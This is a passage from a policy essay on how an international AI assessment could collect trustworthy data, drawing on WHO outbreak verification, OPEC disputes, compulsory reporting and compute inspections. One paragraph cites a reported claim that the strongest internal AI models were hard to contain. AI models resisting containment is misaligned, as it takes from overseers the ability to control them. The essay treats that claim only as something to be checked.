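If a writer put the new numbers directly after the old ones, the figure would rise from 10 to 21 and capacity would seem to have more than doubled. In the year that both datasets covered, the new one recorded 1.4 times as much capacity as the old one. Dividing the third year's figure by 1.4 makes it comparable with the old numbers and gives 21 / 1.4 = 15, a rise of 50%. This works only if the old dataset would have kept missing the same proportion of capacity, which a second year of overlap would help to test. Epoch AI's data centre database covered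 only American sites at its launch, so it had no such overlap with the supercomputer dataset's country shares.

An assessment should also keep its own dated copy of every dataset and web page it uses. Otherwise, nobody can later tell whether a total changed because the thing being counted changed or because the tracker added old entries. Some data, such as the exact values for Chinese supercomputers, can't go in a public archive. A tracker could deposit that data with a university or statistical office that lets approved researchers check it.

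A fallback source is more credible if the assessment names it in advance, along with the event that would trigger the switch, such as twelve months without an update. If the choice is made later, readers may suspect that the source was picked for its numbers. The fallback must also have its own data. The AI Index could not replace Epoch AI's database of models, because it gets those figures from Epoch AI. The OECD's incident monitor could replace the AI Incident Database, but the two count incidents so differently that the assessment would have to use both from the start.

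When OPEC dropped the IEA as a source in 2022, the agency provided a kind of fallback. It promised to make its monthly estimates of OPEC+ production free, so anyone could continue to compare them with OPEC's average.

Funding is harder to secure. Epoch AI gets most of its money from one foundation, and several indicators could end at once if that foundation changed its priorities. Tucker and colleagues want governments to finance the UN panel through a common pool, so that no donor's money pays for a particular report. A pool could also pay trackers, under multi-year contracts to maintain specific data series. The contracts could require trackers to give a year's notice before closing a dataset and to hand over the data and code.

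Public funding would not remove the risk. The World Health Organization (WHO) monitors outbreaks under a binding agreement, but its emergency workforce has still lost 23% of its staff, according to an oversight committee quoted in *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO’s Work in Health Emergencies* (Ramakrishnan, 2026).

### Asking every company the same questions

An assessment could send every large developer the same short list of questions each year and publish the answers side by side. With some cooperation from companies, it could collect figures that no tracker has. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) recommends that AI companies borrow principles from financial and sustainability reporting, including standard topics, the same methods and boundaries from year to year, and a predictable schedule. Both authors have ties to Partnership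 on AI, which has drafted disclosure recommendations, but the principles are old and uncontroversial.

The OECD's questionnaire for the Hiroshima process let companies answer almost every question at any length. It would be better to ask each company how much compute it used for the final training run of its most capable released model, and to offer bands such as 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP or 10²⁶ to 10²⁷. A band would reveal less to rivals than an exact figure, but it would still show whether a model is above or below the EU's threshold.

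The assessment would then record one of five outcomes for each question: the company gave a figure, gave it only to a regulator, doesn't measure it, declined with a reason, or didn't reply. Keeping these separate would distinguish, for example, a company that has never measured its electricity use per model from one that has the figure but withholds it.

Recording refusals also makes averages less misleading. In the earlier example of five companies and a safety test, the published failure rate fell because one company stopped publishing, although every model had become worse. Comparing only the two companies that answered in both years would show a rise from 3% to 4%, which is the right direction but still greatly understates the failure rate.

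An assessment can also ask regulators for totals from the incident reports they hold, which the law keeps largely confidential. It should specify these totals in advance, such as the number of serious incidents by type of harm and the number of developers that reported none. If a regulator refuses, the assessment can record the refusal in the same way.

### How the WHO checks unofficial reports

Journalists and insiders will sometimes report things that no company has confirmed. The WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)*, which bind 197 states, include a procedure for handling unconfirmed reports. Governments revised the regulations after the 2003 SARS outbreak exposed problems in how countries shared information.

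Article 9 of the International Health Regulations lets the WHO use reports from sources other than the government concerned, such as news articles. The WHO must assess these reports by established epidemiological principles and try to verify them with that government before acting on them. It may keep a source's identity confidential only "where it is duly justified".

Under Article 10, the WHO must ask the state to verify any report of an event that could become an international emergency. Within 24 hours, the state has to reply or acknowledge the request and provide whatever public health information is available. The WHO must also offer to help assess the risk. If the state declines the offer and the danger is large enough, the WHO "should" share the information it has with other states, after taking that state's views into account. The word was "may" until an amendment took effect in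 September 2025.

WHO staff describe the daily work in *Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023). Software scans news sites, social media and official pages. Analysts compare a possible signal with other current reports and with past trends, and consult specialists in the disease. They then discard the signal, watch it for up to a week or two, or ask for verification.

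In one example, an analyst finds an article about unexpected deaths from vomiting and diarrhoea in a northern province. Cholera rarely occurs there and the share of patients dying is high, so the analyst passes the report to the WHO's office in the country. Staff there confirm it with the health ministry the next day. The WHO has a presence in 147 countries and territories, and it can sometimes verify an event before the government formally answers.

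States often miss the deadline. The WHO sent 255 verification requests in 2025 and received answers to 61% of them within 24 hours, according to Ramakrishnan, writing for the advocacy group Third World Network. Ramakrishnan complains that nobody explained what happened to the other 100 or so. *Public health event communication under the International Health Regulations (2005)* reports a similar rate in the Western Pacific between 2006 and early 2017, when states answered eight of 13 requests in time. Articles 9 and 10 contain no penalty for a late reply.

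The procedure still seems worth having. The WHO substantiated 396 of the 472 events it assessed in 2025, or 84%. Governments probably reported some of those events themselves, so the figure doesn't measure how reliable the unofficial reports were.

An AI assessment could adapt these steps to check a claim like the one Axios published in November, that the strongest internal models had been hard to contain. Its staff would look for other evidence and write to the companies named and any regulator responsible for them. They could allow a month for replies instead of a day, because a yearly report is less urgent than an epidemic. The assessment would then publish the claim, marked as confirmed, disputed or unanswered.

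This would be weaker than the WHO's version because companies have signed no agreement to reply and the panel has no local offices to collect the information independently. Government institutes such as AISI could collect some of it where they have access.

### Inspections and compulsory reports

A state can go further and require companies to report, as the EU and California do, or inspect their records. Inspection matters because companies still write the reports they are required to submit.

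Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model for 45 days on every chip in one building at Stargate Abilene, where the computing equipment draws 103 MW. At full load this would take:

103 MW × 24 hours × 45 days ≈ 111,000 MWh

If the meter for that equipment showed 220,000 MWh over the three months before the model's release, an inspector would ask what the chips had been doing the rest of the time. They might have been doing something innocent, such as serving customers. The meter reading combines all uses, so the inspector could compare it with logs from the software that assigns jobs to chips, which show each use separately. An outsider with satellite images couldn't separate the uses or make that comparison.

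Neither international assessment could carry out such an inspection, so a national regulator would have to do it and share the result, perhaps only a statement that the reported compute was accurate to within 10%. That would be more useful to an assessment than another outside estimate that is uncertain by a factor of 3, because its errors would be mostly unrelated to the trackers' errors.

### Proposals for the UN panel

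Before the General Assembly created the panel, three political scientists proposed a way for it to hear from companies (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*). The panel's central committee would exclude anyone with direct ties to industry or government. An industry advisory council, with members from large developers and smaller firms, would meet the committee at least three times a year and comment on drafts. The council could add footnotes to the main report if its members were unanimous. Civil society would have a similar council.

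They expect companies to share more when they are asked at regular intervals. This is plausible, and because the panel has freedom over its working methods, it may be able to set up such a council now. But the exchange would be voluntary, and remarks in a meeting are poor evidence for a number. Companies would also see and comment on drafts about themselves, which is acceptable only if readers can find out what changes the companies asked for.

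Tucker and colleagues' proposals would cover that gap. They propose that the panel publish the evidence submitted to it, summaries of its meetings and its responses to expert feedback. They also want a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when a member must step aside. These measures would let outsiders trace a figure that a company had supplied, though they would not bring in new data. Combining the two proposals would be better than adopting either alone. The council would be the place to ask for data, and the panel could cite only written answers kept in a public file.

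### Would naming refusals reduce cooperation?

A company that expects to appear on a list of refusals may stop cooperating with the assessment altogether. Governments can have similar concerns about sharing information, even when they are legally required to do so. *National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations*, a study of the officials who report to the WHO, found no evidence of deliberate non-compliance, but some officials were concerned about how the WHO might use the information they sent.

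AI companies have a mixed record of cooperating with public scoring. In 2024, a year after the Foundation Model Transparency Index's researchers first published scores, most of the developers they approached agreed to write a report, but in 2025 fewer than a third did. Public scoring didn't drive companies away at first, and the later fall could have many causes, including the work of writing a report.

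The assessment could limit the damage by naming companies only when they refuse to answer one of a few core questions, warning them beforehand and printing their reasons. It would lose little by naming a company that was never going to answer those questions. It would lose more if a company that gives useful confidential help withdrew it in protest. If that happened, the assessment should keep the list of refusals and report the withdrawal.

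### Does secrecy protect security?

Some information clearly needs to stay secret. A description of how a developer guards its model weights could help a thief, and Pilz and colleagues had good reason to withhold the names of Chinese supercomputers after earlier sources disappeared. Totals and broad ranges seem safer to disclose, since it is hard to see how an attacker would use the fact that training a model took between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP. If the timing is sensitive, a company could supply the figure a year late, and an assessment could still use it to correct its old estimates.

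The WHO's rule on sources is a good model because it requires whoever wants secrecy to justify it. Under a similar rule, a company that withheld information on security grounds would have to name the harm it feared, and a regulator with access to the information could judge whether the fear was reasonable.

### Will states fight over which trackers count?

Those being assessed will dispute the figures if the figures harm their interests. OPEC+ commissioned its first review of how much oil each member can produce and planned to use it to set output targets for 2027. The consultants put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day. Iraq and Kazakhstan disputed their results as too low, and on 29 November 2026 the group postponed using the review, as Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler (2026) report in *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*. Iraq had warned that it might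 leave if its quota didn't rise. Its oil ministry has since denied considering leaving, according to Lee (2026) in *Iraq Reaffirms OPEC Commitment*.

No AI quota depends on the UN panel's figures, so the stakes are lower for now. They would rise if governments used country shares of computing power to justify export controls or divide up obligations. China could also object that American organisations compile much of the data.

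The panel can publish its criteria for choosing trackers before it has their estimates, and print each estimate beside the average. It should remove a tracker only for a stated fault in its method, not for disagreeing with the others. For the disputes that remain, Morse and colleagues suggest a council of 40 states that could change the report's wording only by a two-thirds majority, though any single state could add a footnote of dissent. A government that rejected a tracker's estimate could use the footnote to give its own figure and source.
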